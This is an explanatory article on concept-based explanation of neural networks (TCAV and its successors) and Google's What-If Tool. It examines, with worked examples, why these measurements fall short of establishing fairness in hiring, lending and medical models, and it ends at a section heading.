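# Concept-based explanation of neural network predictions and its limits for fairness analysis

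## What do these explanations describe, and what must a fairness audit establish?

Concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms people already use, such as stripes, sex or skin tone. It belongs to explainable AI, machine-learning research that tries to make models understandable to the people who build them or are affected by their decisions. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They already had fairness in mind, and named gender and protected groups among the things an analyst might test for.

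Suppose a company uses a neural network to sort job applicants, and an auditor can find the concept "female" inside the network and measure how much that concept affects the result. What this measurement describes differs from what a fairness audit has to show, and by more than it first appears, so the audit may be less complete than it seems.

### From an input to a decision

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to a class. The input is represented as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or income and age, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer with *m* neurons produces *m* activations, which can be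 treated as a vector, or a point in *m*-dimensional space.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference *z* between the logits matters. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so *z* = 0 gives 50% and *z* = 2 gives about 88%.

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, and the model approves every applicant above it. The probability can therefore change a good deal without changing the decision. An applicant whose probability falls from 88% to 80% is still approved if the threshold is 50%, but is rejected if it is 85%.

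The other tool is the gradient, which gives the rate at which an output changes as each number feeding into it changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses a simple model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and −2, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, whatever the inputs are. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, and it gives the slope only at that input. The slope may flatten or reverse further away. One can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels or the activations of a middle layer.

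### Why researchers moved from pixels to concepts

The saliency map has long been the usual way to explain a neural network's predictions about images. A basic saliency map shows the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, so the brightest regions are where small changes would affect the logit most.

Kim and colleagues had two complaints about saliency maps. First, each map covers one picture, so anyone who wants to know about a whole class has to look through the maps one by one and form an impression. If the ears are brighter in the map of one cat picture than in another, it is still unclear how important ears are to the class "cat". Second, the analyst cannot choose which concepts a map highlights.

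They also tested whether people could interpret the saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong, and checked each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy held up, the network had been relying on the picture rather than the caption. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps for two of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

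That experiment was small, used odd images, and was run by people who had a rival method to offer. The wider evidence is slightly more favourable to saliency maps. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that the maps sometimes improved people's performance, but quite often made no difference or even made it worse. Part of the problem is that a map can show where in the image the score is sensitive without showing what the network does with the information there. This makes the maps nearly useless for fairness analysis, because a bright patch over a face looks the same whether the network is responding to sex, skin tone, age or a smile. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) still counts them among the dominant techniques, but notes that researchers have repeatedly questioned their trustworthiness.

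Concepts were meant to supply the missing "what", but there is still no settled definition of a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) conceded that a precise definition is "not easy" and listed desirable properties instead: an example of a concept should mean something by itself, as a patch of striped texture does but a single pixel doesn't, and it should resemble other examples of the same concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) found that definitions still varied across the literature, and *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) treats a common definition as an open problem.

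TCAV uses a more modest definition, in which a concept is a property people can name and a set of examples defines it for each test. To test for "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images from a search engine. Defining concepts by example makes the method flexible, but it also means that "female" in such a test stands for whatever the chosen photographs of women have in common, which may differ from what a court or a job applicant means by sex.

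### What an audit measures

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to distinguish the legal category from the data column that represents it, since the column may be missing or guessed from other information.

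Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not do much to make a model fair, because ordinary data contain many proxies, which are features that carry information about the attribute without naming it. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) mentions that zip codes can stand in for race and résumé keywords for gender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features "redundant encodings" and rejects "fairness through unawareness", the practice of ignoring protected attributes, because of them.

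Under European Union law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Grazioso and colleagues expect most algorithmic cases to be indirect, because the harm occurs through proxies. A statistical gap between groups does not by itself prove discrimination, though it can shift the burden of proof to whoever runs the system. Neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias.

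Three fairness measures are common. In their definitions, A is a person's group, Y = 1 if the person merits the favourable prediction, and Ŷ = 1 if the model gives it.

- Demographic parity: each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is equal across groups.
- Equal opportunity: people who merit the favourable prediction receive it at the same rate in each group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is equal.
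- Equal accuracy: the model is right equally often in each group, so P(Ŷ = Y | A) is equal.

Take a hiring model and 200 invented applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 35 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 15 |
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate among the qualified (equal opportunity) | 90% | 70% |
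| Correct decisions (equal accuracy) | 90% | 70% |

The model satisfies demographic parity exactly and fails the other two measures by 20 points. It rejects 30% of qualified women but only 10% of qualified men, and it selects 15 unqualified women, which brings the selection rate for women up to the rate for men. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. Under the rules adopted by its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), the audit must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity with the rate of the most selected category. The model above scores a perfect ratio of 1 on that test.

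Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity with this pattern in mind. They pointed out that it can arise unintentionally, for instance when the training data include few people from one group and the model is therefore worse at identifying that group's qualified members. Demographic parity can also rule out a model that makes no mistakes. If 50% of the men but only 30% of the women were qualified, such a model would select 50% of the men and 30% of the women, which violates demographic parity.

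The alternatives also have flaws. Equal opportunity relies on the record of who was qualified, so if biased managers wrote that record, the measure is biased too. Equal accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. With 100 applicants of each sex, a model could be 80% accurate for both while rejecting 20 qualified women and hiring 20 unqualified men.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

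None of the figures in the table shows why the women fared worse. Perhaps the model penalised them for being women, or perhaps it had too few of them to learn from. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind oblivious, because they depend only on the joint record of group, merit and prediction, and they proved that situations which differ in how fair they seem can leave identical records. To get further an auditor has to examine the model, and then there are four separate things to ask:

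1. Is the attribute encoded in the network? That is, can someone recover an applicant's sex from the activations more accurately than by chance?
2. Does the output respond to it? Does the logit move when the activations shift in the direction that stands for the attribute?
3. Does changing the attribute change decisions?
4. Do groups fare differently?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, made this point about encoding in research on language. A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Its success shows that the property and the activations are correlated, but not whether the network uses the property in its own predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that later layers may never use it.

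The clearest numbers come from medical imaging. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the activation vectors that several networks produce for chest X-rays. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.942 for sex. They then subtracted the part of the vector that varied linearly with sex and retrained the disease classifiers, whose scores fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict from the vector (0.774), yet removing it lowered the scores by 0.018. Removing race lowered them by 0.0015 on average, while the gap in performance between racial groups averaged 0.069.

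So how strongly a network encodes an attribute is a poor indicator of how much its predictions depend on it, and neither figure measures the gap between groups. The study does not fully rule out that the networks use sex, because the subtraction removed only linear traces, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards with an AUROC of 0.97.

Researchers disagree about whether encoding a protected attribute makes a model unfair. In 2024 *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reported, across X-rays, eye scans and skin images, that disease models encode age, race and sex and are also unfair across those groups. It presented this result under the heading that encoding "leads to fairness gaps". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, had written that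 it was unclear how one could establish whether a model uses such information. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, think the worry rests on a misunderstanding. If a disease is more common in one group, a network that encodes only signs of the disease will also reveal something about group membership. Removing that information can also do harm. On Adult, a census data set, their most thorough removal cut the gap in favourable predictions from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40. On this evidence, finding a protected attribute in the activations is a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself establish unfairness.

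The remaining questions can also have different answers. A logit can respond to sex without moving anyone across the decision threshold. A model can also use sex openly while qualified people in both groups succeed equally often. Hardt and colleagues' remedy for unequal opportunity does this by setting a different threshold for each group, so changing an applicant's recorded sex would change some decisions.

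### Two families of method

Each method addresses one or two of these questions. In TCAV and related methods, the analyst gathers examples with and without a concept, finds the direction in a layer's activations that separates them, and uses gradients to check whether a class's logit rises along that direction. This tests whether the output responds to the concept, and how cleanly the direction separates the examples gives some evidence about whether the layer encodes the concept. The analyst needs access to the network's activations and gradients, which the owner of a commercial system may well refuse.

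The other family needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The main example here is the What-If Tool, an open-source program from Google Research described in *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019). It lets users test a model on hypothetical cases and compare its results across groups. The paper's examples include whether a woman would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female". Changing the entry for sex and rerunning the model shows whether the decision changes, and the group comparisons show who fares worse. This edit answers a narrower question than the wording suggests, because it leaves her job history and everything else in the file unchanged. Counterfactual fairness, a standard that relies on a causal model, takes into account that those might also have been different.

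## How does TCAV measure a model's sensitivity to a concept?

TCAV analyzes a trained network without changing it. For the class "zebra" and the concept "striped", the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the "zebra" logit.

### From examples to a direction

Kim and colleagues split the network into two functions at a layer the analyst chooses. The lower part, *f*, turns an input *x* into a vector of *m* activations. The upper part, *h*, turns those activations into the logit for a class *k*.

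The analyst next assembles a probe set of striped things and random pictures, runs them through the network up to the chosen layer, and records the activations there. Each picture's activations define one point. If the layer responds to stripes at all, the points for the striped pictures should lie somewhat apart from the rest. The pictures don't have to come from the training data, and "striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

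The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, w · a + b, and labels a point "striped" when the sum is above zero. The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The weights form a vector, w, that is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to a length of 1, this vector is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

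Training produces a vector even when the two groups overlap too much to separate, so it is worth testing the classifier on pictures it has not seen. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer, while those for people and objects became more accurate in the higher layers.

Kim and colleagues also checked what the vectors had captured by ranking pictures by how closely their activations lined up with a CAV. Ranking pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes in the top three places, and ranking neckties by a CAV for "model women" put women wearing neckties in the top three. They reasonably took this as a sign that the vectors matched their concepts, but the pinstripes also show that the "CEO" vector reflected business clothes, so an auditor using it to test for a job title would also have been testing for suits.

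### From a direction to a score

The CAV is a direction, and the gradient gives the slope of the logit in any direction. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class *k* to concept *C* for an input *x* as the slope along the CAV, v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The middle expression is the change in the logit when the activations for *x* move a tiny step ε along the CAV, divided by the size of the step. The right-hand side gives the same value and is quicker to compute. It multiplies each entry of the logit's gradient with respect to the activations by the matching entry of the CAV, then adds up the results.

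The TCAV score is then the fraction of the inputs in class *k*, a set written X_k, that have a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = |{x ∈ X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

In a made-up example with five inputs from the class, the layer has two activations and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The gradient for the first input is (1, 0), so its sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

| Input | Gradient | Sensitivity | Sensitivity if every gradient is 1,000 times larger |
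|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 600 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | −100 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 800 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | −200 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 200 |
| TCAV score | | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.6. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 makes the logit 1,000 times more sensitive to the concept, but the score stays at 0.6 because no sign changes. If the table described a "female" CAV in two hiring models, sex might have a negligible effect in one and a huge effect in the other, and an auditor with only the scores could not tell them apart. A concept that raises the logit very slightly for three inputs and lowers it steeply for two would also score 0.6.

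Kim and colleagues noted that the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity and that a different measure could also account for its size. They preferred the simple count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

Descriptions of the score for a general audience have been less precise. In Quanta Magazine's interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), the lead author, Been Kim, explained it as how much the probability of a cancer prediction increases, expressed as a number between zero and one. On the page where they published their code, Kim and colleagues write that TCAV can show "how much race or gender was important" to an image classifier. Both descriptions imply that the score measures the size of a concept's effect, which it does not. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the concept accounts for 60% of a prediction, or that 60%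 of the pictures contain it.

The TCAV score can mislead a fairness audit because it is based on the slope of a single logit, whereas a model's probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Suppose a small step along "female" raises the "hire" logit by 0.1 for every applicant and the "reject" logit by 0.3. The TCAV score for "hire" is then 1, the highest possible, even though the step lowers the predicted probability of "hire" for every applicant. With two classes, an auditor can avoid this by using the slope of the difference between the logits instead.

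The formula also pools everyone in the class. For a hiring model, the score for "hire" covers all applicants labeled "hire", so it doesn't compare men with women. An auditor could compute a separate score for each sex, but each score would still be the share of applicants with a positive slope, not a selection or error rate.

### Repeated runs and relative concepts

Any two sets of pictures will yield a CAV, even two random sets, so a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time, and compute a score from each CAV. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score is further from 0.5 than the spread of the scores would explain.

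The benchmark is 0.5 because reversing a CAV flips the sign of every sensitivity, which would turn the score of 0.6 in the example above into 0.4. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its scores should average 0.5. An average reliably below 0.5 also passes the test and means that the concept tends to lower the logit. To reduce false positives, Kim and colleagues halve the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it.

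With 500 runs, the test can detect very small departures from 0.5. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, and the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. This is strong evidence that the slope is positive slightly more often than not, but so small a difference may not matter in practice.

A failed test is just as easy to misread. In a hiring model, "female" might raise the logit for applicants to nursing jobs and lower it for applicants to engineering jobs. With equal numbers of each, the score is 0.5 and the concept fails the test, even though the model discriminates in both directions. Been Kim told Quanta Magazine that a failed test amounts to "I don't know", and also that the concept doesn't look important to the model. The first interpretation is safer. Scores can also vary considerably between runs, which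 *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes partly to counting every sensitivity as either 0 or 1.

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions because the pictures have so much in common. To separate such concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to distinguish one concept from the other, instead of from random pictures, and call the result a relative CAV. For textures, they train it to distinguish striped pictures from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones.

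The meaning of the score depends on which images the concept is contrasted with. A CAV that separates women from random pictures may mostly represent the presence of a person, since many random pictures contain nobody. Contrasting women with men removes that problem, but the CAV for "male" is then the CAV for "female" reversed. If "female" scores 0.8, "male" scores 0.2 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), so a report that lists both scores is reporting a single measurement.

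### The original experiments

Checking an explanation method is hard because nobody knows what a large network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built networks for which they could roughly work this out. They trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, each with a different rate of wrong captions. At a noise level of 0%, a picture of a cab always carried the word "cab". At 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word such as "rabbit".

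Kim and colleagues checked the TCAV scores against each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. For each class, they made one CAV from its pictures and another from captions in images whose other pixels were all shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks appeared from their accuracy to rely more on the picture, and the scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on pictures without captions and had higher scores for the picture concept. This is the best evidence in the original work that the score follows what a network relies on. However, the comparison covers only four networks, and accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify a picture without the words, which is not quite the same as how much it used them when they were there. A printed word is also much easier to separate from a vegetable than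 a woman's sex is from her hair, clothes and make-up.

Crowd workers read saliency maps from the same networks correctly only 52% of the time. Each worker saw maps for one network, four pictures at a time. The two kinds of saliency map never both conveyed the right answer. The workers never saw a TCAV score, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better with TCAV.

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, so Kim and colleagues used those signs as concepts and discussed the results with a doctor. At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. At grade 1, the score was surprisingly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more serious grade. The network was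 also known to often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and Kim and colleagues connected the two findings. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

This explanation is plausible, but the formula doesn't fully support it. A high score at grade 1 means the aneurysm direction raises the grade 1 logit, which taken alone makes grade 1 more likely. To push images into grade 2, the same direction would have to raise the grade 2 logit faster, and we can't tell from the score whether it does, because the score uses only signs. No one reported reducing the aneurysms' influence to see whether the errors went away.

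In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them as zebras with near-total confidence. One of the images was essentially random noise. The TCAV scores for these images showed a different pattern from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggested that such differences might help detect tampering, though they would not be a full defence.

### Aprons, ping-pong balls and claims about bias

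The results on sex and race come from GoogleNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers that sort photographs into everyday categories. Many of the findings were unsurprising, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. In a test with only 30 pictures per concept, "arms" was the most important concept tested for dumbbells, which is consistent with earlier work in which a network generated an image of a dumbbell with an arm attached.

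In two more troubling results, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", more so in layers nearer the output. Nobody had trained either network to recognise sex or race. The ping-pong result matched an earlier finding that Kim and colleagues credit to *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017). Stock and Cisse looked for bias by having people examine images that typify a category as the model has learned it, along with images that fit it badly. Kim and colleagues described their own result as quantitative confirmation of this qualitative finding.

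Agreement between two such different methods makes a fluke less likely, so it seems reasonable to conclude that the networks had learned an association present in their training photographs. The implications for fairness are less clear, because Kim and colleagues did not report whether the networks recognised aprons less reliably on men, or ping-pong balls less reliably next to players of some races. A network could associate aprons with women and still recognise every apron on a man. No one receives or loses anything when a program labels an apron, so these results also could not have shown an unfair decision.

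Google's chief executive made a larger claim for TCAV at the company's developer conference in May 2019, presenting it as a way to address bias. Pichai (2019), in *At I/O '19*, said it could reveal whether a model trained to detect doctors had mistakenly treated being male as an important characteristic of doctors because its training pictures showed more men. He said Google had released the code "so everyone can make their AI systems fairer".

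A high TCAV score for "male" in a model that detects doctors would be a sensible reason to check how often the model misses female doctors. But the score can't replace that check or show what to change.

Been Kim's example of exposing a flaw was a cancer model with a high score for a bluish tint in the images. In that case, she said, the doctors have "just identified a problem". The tint should have no influence, so knowing the direction of its effect gives the doctors most of what they need, unless the tint accompanies something that should matter. Sex is usually harder to judge, because it may be medically relevant to a diagnosis or may change a logit too little to alter any decision. In either case, the auditor needs to know the size of the effect and its consequences for each group.

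### Faster versions

Later researchers have changed nearly every part of the procedure, and much of their work has aimed to make it faster. Training a classifier hundreds of times is slow when a layer has hundreds of thousands of activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) skips the training. It averages the activations of the concept examples, subtracts the average of all the examples, and scales the result to a length of 1. On Inception V3, this cut the average time for one CAV from 44.7 seconds to 0.4, which reduces 500 runs from about six hours to a little over three minutes. Across all the networks tested, FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at best.

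Others had also used averages. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a study of abusive-language classifiers in which the researchers averaged only the concept examples, to make the choice of random examples matter less. *ConEx* (2026) builds its CAVs by subtracting one average from another.

The shortcut does not always give the same direction as a trained classifier. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two agree under strong assumptions, including that activations within each group vary equally in every direction. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations. The group averages differ by 1 on each, but the variances within each group are 1 for the first activation and 9 for the second. FastCAV points along (1, 1). Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier that they use to link the two methods, divides each difference by the variance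 and points along (1, 0.11). For an input where the logit's gradient is (−0.5, 1), the logit rises along FastCAV's direction but falls along Fisher's.

In practice the new and old vectors were fairly close, mostly at angles of roughly 26 to 37 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.9 to 0.8). The new vectors separated concept examples from random ones about as well as the old ones did. Schmalwasser and colleagues advise using at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues had for dumbbells. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the original kind of test on ladybirds, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged". The researchers suspect that the stripes are blades of grass in the background.

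*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the computation of sensitivities. Many image classifiers end with a linear step, in which the logit is w · a + b. The gradient with respect to a is w for every input, so every picture in the class has the same sensitivity, w · v, and the TCAV score for a single CAV must be either 0 or 1. One dot product can therefore replace a pass through the network for every picture.

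The proof also changes how one should read scores from the end of a network. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" in classifiers that sort photographs of celebrities into blond and not blond. At the last block of Inception V3, classifier-trained CAVs gave "necktie" an average score of 0.533 over 30 runs for the not-blond class. In each run the score was either 1 (all of the pictures) or 0 (none of them). Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 average 0.533, and the reported spread fits that pattern too. The average therefore doesn't mean that neckties mattered for about half the pictures. As the remaining part of a network gets closer to linear, scores tend towards the extremes even if the underlying effect stays the same size. This may have contributed to the race result for ping-pong balls, which grew stronger towards the output.

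Aslam and colleagues also propose using the score from this second-to-last layer to approximate the scores of the few layers before it. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores. It was above 0.75 for up to four layers back in most of their tests, but much lower in some cases. On ImageNet, a big collection of everyday photographs, agreement in one network fell to 0.35 four layers back when they built the CAVs from averages, and they recommend returning to trained classifiers for such data. The reduction in running time was modest, between 12% and 32% in their comparison.

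### Concepts that don't fit a single direction

A deeper objection is that a straight line may not be able to separate examples of a concept from other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that sorts animals into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network needs to keep the four species apart, but it doesn't need to put the two striped ones on the same side. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square in the network's activations, with lions and cows in the other two, no straight line separates striped animals from plain ones, even though the network distinguishes all four species perfectly.

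They solve this by training a classifier with a curved boundary and treating the concept as a region, which can include several separate clusters. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region. TCAR's correlation with the share of each class that had the concept, according to human annotators, was 0.86 for photographs of birds and 1.00 for handwritten digits, compared with 0.52 and 0.60 for TCAV.

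That comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR measures almost exactly the share of a class that has the concept. It uses no gradient and does not measure whether the logit depends on the concept. If 80% of the nurses in a set of photographs are women, a good "female" region will give the class "nurse" a TCAR score of about 0.8 whether or not the network uses sex to recognise nurses, and an auditor could get the same figure by counting the women.

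Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the gradient and let the direction vary from one input to the next. They retrain a copy of the network to predict the concept, and call the resulting function *g*. At each input, the gradient of *g* shows which way to move the activations to increase the concept there. The score for that input is

CG(x) = (∇g · ∇h) / ‖∇g‖²

Here both gradients are with respect to the activations. The result is the change in the logit per unit change in the predicted concept, so it has a size as well as a sign. If *g* is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and the signs match TCAV's, which explains why TCAV can work well when a linear *g* fits.

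Bai and colleagues tested Concept Gradient on an artificial problem with a known answer. The output was a weighted sum of two concepts, with weights of 0.36 and 0.23, and each concept was a sine wave of one input. Concept Gradient recovered the weights with a typical error of 0.06. TCAV's sensitivities, at the best of three layers, were off by about 0.19, nearly as much as the smaller weight. They also ranked 112 attributes by importance for each of a set of bird photographs. Concept Gradient's top 30 included 98% of the attributes the bird had, compared with 73% for TCAV. This test has the same weakness as the one for TCAR, since a bird can have a black bill without the network using the bill to identify it. The artificial problem is more informative for an auditor who wants to know how much an attribute matters, but its concepts had exact formulas. For sex or race, someone has to supply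 labels for the copied network to learn from.

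## How does the What-If Tool show what a model would do in other cases?

To use TCAV, an analyst has to find a direction for a concept inside the network. But in a table of loan applicants, sex and age may already be columns, so an auditor can change an entry and run the model again. The What-If Tool, which Google released in September 2018, lets people do this with very little code. The user loads a trained model of almost any kind and a sample of cases, and the tool runs the model on the cases and displays the predictions.

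Wexler and colleagues first hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the What-If Tool. After testing it with a variety of people, they settled for users with some machine-learning experience, because running it requires a trained model and a data set, both of which an outside auditor may lack.

### Two ways to a higher score

The main example in Wexler and colleagues' paper uses US census records and two models, a neural network and a linear classifier, that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The researchers ran both models on 500 people and picked one person for whom the predictions differed. The network gave this person a score of 0.336 for high income, below the threshold of 0.5. The person had a capital gain of $3,411. When the researchers changed only that entry, to $20,000, and reran the network, the score rose to 0.991.

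They also used the tool to find the nearest counterfactual example, which is the most similar case in the data for which the model made a different prediction. This was someone slightly younger who worked more hours a week. The model predicted a high income for this person despite a capital gain of $0, whereas it had predicted a high income for the original person only after their capital gain was raised.

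Both results are correct, because the network's score doesn't rise steadily with capital gains. A small gain lowers the score and a large one raises it. The tool shows this in a partial dependence plot, which it draws by taking a single case, substituting a series of values for one feature, rerunning the model each time and plotting the scores. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gain, and the network had learned to mostly ignore a zero. The person with $3,411 was in the dip between zero and the large gains, so either removing the gain or making it large enough would raise the score.

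The search for a similar person was also likely to return someone with no capital gain, because the tool can only return people in the data, most of whom have none, and $0 is much closer to $3,411 than $20,000 is. The longer working hours may also have contributed to the change in prediction. To learn whether the difference in capital gain was enough to change the prediction by itself, a user would have to set the capital gain to zero in the original record and rerun the network.

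TCAV relies on gradients, and a gradient would give only the slope at $3,411, not the high scores on both sides. The plot can also miss the dip, because by default the tool tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Capital gains in the census data go up to $100,000, so these values would be about $11,000 apart, and the first two could fall on either side of the dip. Users can choose a narrower range.

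A linear classifier has no such dips, since its score can only move one way as a numeric feature increases. *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial from Google's People + AI Research team, applies the tool to a linear model and 5,000 census records. Changing one person's age from 42 to 48 raised the score from 0.472 to 0.510, just over the threshold. The nearest counterfactual example was also slightly older and had a different occupation, but was otherwise identical. Both the edit and the comparison suggest that a higher age raises the score, though the comparison alone couldn't separate the effect of age from that of occupation.

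The tool can also average the partial dependence plots of all the cases. As with a TCAV score, opposite effects can cancel out and make the average flat. A plot that is flat for every individual case is more informative. One researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test cases and found that the plot for a feature that should have mattered was flat in every case they looked at. A previously unnoticed bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production.

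### How the tool measures similarity

The nearest counterfactual example depends on what "nearest" means. For a numeric feature, the tool takes the difference between two cases and divides it by the feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature such as sex, the distance is zero if the two cases match. If they don't, it is the probability that any two cases in the data would share a value. By default the tool adds up the distances for all the features:

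distance = Σ |difference| / (standard deviation) + Σ (probability of sharing a value, for each mismatch)

The first sum covers the numeric features and the second covers the categorical ones. Users can also choose to square the distances, add the squares and take the square root.

The 500 census records cover 339 men and 161 women. The chance that two people drawn from them have the same sex is (339/500)² + (161/500)², or about 0.56, so a difference in sex adds about 0.56 to the distance. If a feature has 100 equally common values, such as the police officer who stopped someone, the chance that two records share a value is 100 × (1/100)², or 0.01. A difference in sex therefore counts about 56 times as much as a difference in officer.

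It is somewhat reasonable for the rule to give a mismatch more weight when most pairs of cases match on a feature, because the mismatch is then more unusual. But protected attributes often have only a few values, or one value that covers most people, so the rule gives differences in them a large weight. With two values, the weight is at least 0.5. In the walkthrough's data, more than 4,200 of the 5,000 people are white, so a difference in race has a weight of at least 0.70.

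This can hide the comparison that would most interest an auditor. Suppose the model rejects a woman's loan application but approves a man whose record is identical apart from sex, and another woman whose record is identical except that she is five years older. If the standard deviation of age is 13 years, the older woman is at a distance of 5/13, or 0.38, and the man is at 0.56. The tool displays the older woman because she is closer, so the auditor sees a difference in age and may never learn about the man.

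The rule is only a default, and *What-If Tool 1.4 released* (Wexler, 2019) announced that users could write their own distance functions in Python. An auditor could make a difference in sex add nothing to the distance, which would put the man first. For models that predict a number instead of a class, the tool looks for the most similar case whose prediction differs by at least a set amount, by default one standard deviation of the predictions (Google PAIR, *Find a Counterfactual*).

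Choosing from real records guarantees that the comparison case exists, but in a small sample the nearest one may differ in many ways. Other programs construct a case instead. The software library DiCE generates several altered versions of a case, each of which would get a different prediction from the original, and tries to keep the changes few and small. Users can specify which values are allowed, since a suggestion outside a feature's possible range is of little use.

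Neither kind of example shows what would have happened to a person whose life had been different. The nearest counterfactual example describes a different person. Wexler and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "counterfactual" may confuse readers who know the term from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

### The Boston police records

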